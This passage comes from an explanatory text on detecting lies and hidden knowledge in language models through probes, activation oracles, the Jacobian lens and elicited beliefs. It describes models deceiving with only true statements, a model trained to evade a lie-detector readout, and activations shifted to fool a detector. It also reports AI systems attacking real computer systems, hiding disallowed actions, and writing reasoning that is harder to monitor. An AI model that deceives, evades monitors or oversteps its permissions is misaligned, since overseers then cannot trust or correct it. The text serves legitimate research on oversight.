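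The researchers also tried to detect false answers after the models had given them. The simplest method was the most effective: they showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored model did about as well at this as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the 8-billion-parameter model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate worked much less well, and it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

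Probes did nearly as well as this for the smaller model and worse for the larger one, with much less computation. They were trained on 306 pairs of texts in which the model gave the same reply, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. Since the replies were identical, the probes may have learned to detect a context that calls for falsehood rather than the falsehood itself. Either kind of probe would be useful against censorship, but only a probe for falsehood would catch an unintentional mistake that a model makes because its evaluators shared it.

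### Getting past the detector

A detector of false statements can miss deception that uses only true ones. An estate agent who tells a buyer that a surveyor inspected the roof last year, but leaves out that it failed the inspection, has said nothing false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive this way when guided by examples. A reporter that answers questions about the roof would help only if someone thought to ask about it.

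Models can also learn to defeat a detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout of knowledge that a model won't reveal, and a model trained specifically to evade it. The paper recommends using the readout as one signal among several in an audit. Evasion matters most if developers use such a readout in training, for example by penalising a model whenever its answer disagrees with the readout. The model could reduce the penalty by answering honestly, or by changing its activations until the readout agrees with a false answer. Changing the activations would be overoptimisation again, with the detector in place of the reward model. Using the detector only for checking puts less pressure on the model to evade it, though some pressure remains if developers keep retraining until the detector finds nothing.

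### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so a developer has to know what to look for. Newer methods allow open questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about activations given to them as input. A user might ask what the model that produced the activations is trying to do, without first training a probe for a particular goal.

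The oracle receives the activations after its second layer, scaled to match the size of its own activations there. It is trained on tasks with known answers, such as identifying the text that came before or after the point where the activations were recorded. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained on a varied mixture of tasks also worked in situations unlike those in training. These oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on tests of uncovering a model's hidden properties.

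It is hard to tell where an oracle's answers come from. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just read, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. In the care-home example, a developer could give an oracle the activations from answer A and ask whether the figure is invented. The oracle might reconstruct the sentence containing the figure and answer "yes" because the figure looks suspicious. The evaluator could have made the same guess by reading answer A, and it would not show whether the model had represented the figure as invented.

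*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. To improve oracles, the paper proposes better conversational training data, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger signal from the activations. Oracles given extra training on particular tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes on those tasks. Oracles therefore seem most useful for exploring, when nobody yet knows which probe to train. Once an oracle has suggested something specific, a probe may be the better way to check it.

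The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers without training a second language model to explain them. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed rule for translating activations into words. If you asked a model for the capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag, the lens might show "Canada" before the model answered "Ottawa". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version. Some positions give very noisy tables that distort the average. The new lens therefore groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and mostly discards the groups that translate badly. It showed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey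 ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Even a good translation may depend on how the question is asked. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, then repeated them in other words, formats, contexts and languages. They used the Jacobian lens to put activations from different layers on a common scale, and measured how far each question's representation moved when the question changed. For questions that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, it also answered 83.8% of the new versions correctly when the representation was stable, and 66.3% when it was not. Larger models were not always more stable. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while stability fell. A reading taken from a single phrasing could therefore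 miss knowledge that another phrasing would reveal.

Research on models' internals already has practical uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One use is investigating misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and explaining such an incident often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

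One reason for the change is that what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

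### Asking the model instead

A developer can ask a model what it believes before reading its activations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well a model's stated probability predicts what else it says and does about the same question. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models decided whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

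Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rough judgement of likelihood and 13 asked for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a bet that wins 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 if it does not is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The threshold is the same if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or if the instruction is to act above 33%.

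Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number $z$, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $a$, they assumed that

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a=0\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the prompt and $\beta$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. They inferred $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If the model had no consistent view of the case, the predictions would fail.

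For the most capable models they succeeded. The measure of success was concordance, the share of pairs of answers that the predictions put in the right order, for which guessing gives 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones did much worse. The researchers next inferred the belief from the stated probability alone, and compared its concordance $c_1$ with the concordance $c_{\text{all}}$ from using all the other answers:

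$$\frac{c_1-0.5}{c_{\text{all}}-0.5}.$$

If all the other answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the ratio after subtracting 0.5 from each would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. The ratio was above 90% for the best models, so one question captured nearly everything that the longer set of questions did. The strongest models also came close to applying the thresholds in their instructions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was framed as a bet.

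A model's belief could change between attempts, however. When two models each reasoned about a case several times from the start, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning they had followed. A developer who asks a model for a probability might therefore get a different one by asking again.

The finding shows that capable models are consistent, but not that they are honest. Smolin and Wilder inferred belief from what the models said and chose, not from their activations. A model that always answered like a mistaken evaluator could state the probability that evaluator would give and make every decision to match. It would score very well on this test, and the belief inferred from its behaviour would be the evaluator's. The tasks also gave the models no reason to mislead anyone. The censored models, which had been trained to mislead, often answered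 direct questions falsely, although asking in a different way could recover the truth.

Asking a model and reading its activations therefore work best as checks on each other. If the model's answer gives a 5% chance that its code has a bug and a probe gives 80%, a developer has a reason to look at the code, whichever is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because both the answer and the probe could reflect what people are likely to think.

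### Questions whose answers nobody knows

All these tests used questions with known answers, but evaluators will most need help with questions whose answers they cannot verify. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* describes this as the main difficulty, since the patterns a probe finds have to keep working on those questions.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why a probe that succeeds on known answers may not succeed on other questions. To train or test a probe for truth, researchers need statements whose truth is settled. Among such statements, the true ones are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe for any of these properties would get the same score. On a question that scientists have wrong, a probe for truth and a probe for scientific opinion would give opposite answers, and the developer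 would not know which one they had. Negated sentences are easy to add to the data, but telling these two probes apart would require settled truths that scientists do not accept, which are much harder to find.

This is the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator again, now inside the model. Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly, because a probe uses more than an agent's behaviour. Reading activations might make the direct translator easier to find. The experiments with Bob are some evidence for this, since probes found the true answer where the model's behaviour gave the wrong one. But the experimenters knew the true answer, and so did the people whose writing the model had learned from.

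Developers could make the tests harder in stages. They could train a probe on questions that non-specialists can check, then test it on questions that only specialists can check. This would expose a probe that tracks what non-specialists believe, but not one that tracks what specialists believe. A stronger test would use questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will. Researchers could record a probe's output for the outcome of an unpublished experiment or the truth of an unproved theorem, and compare it with the eventual result. The most informative cases would be those where most specialists turned out to be wrong. These would be rare, and the model might have been wrong too, but a probe that did well on them could hardly be tracking specialist opinion.

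A model must also have worked out the answer before anyone can read it from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and is actually doing so. The model that wrote the figure in answer A may have just produced a number that fitted the sentence. If so, it would not have represented the figure as false, though there might be some sign that the figure did not come from anything it remembered. A developer could ask the model to check the figure and read its activations while it did so, but this would help only if the model had enough information to tell whether the figure was false.

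Questions of value are harder still. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect whether an answer is good and uses it to choose between B, which helps the man persuade his mother, and C, which asks what she wants. The probe might be detecting what most people approve of, what the company's guidelines favour or what this evaluator would say. It is useful for a model to represent all of these, just as it is useful to represent what Alice thinks of a film. Checking the probe against the facts would work for invented figures, but it could not show which of these the probe was detecting.
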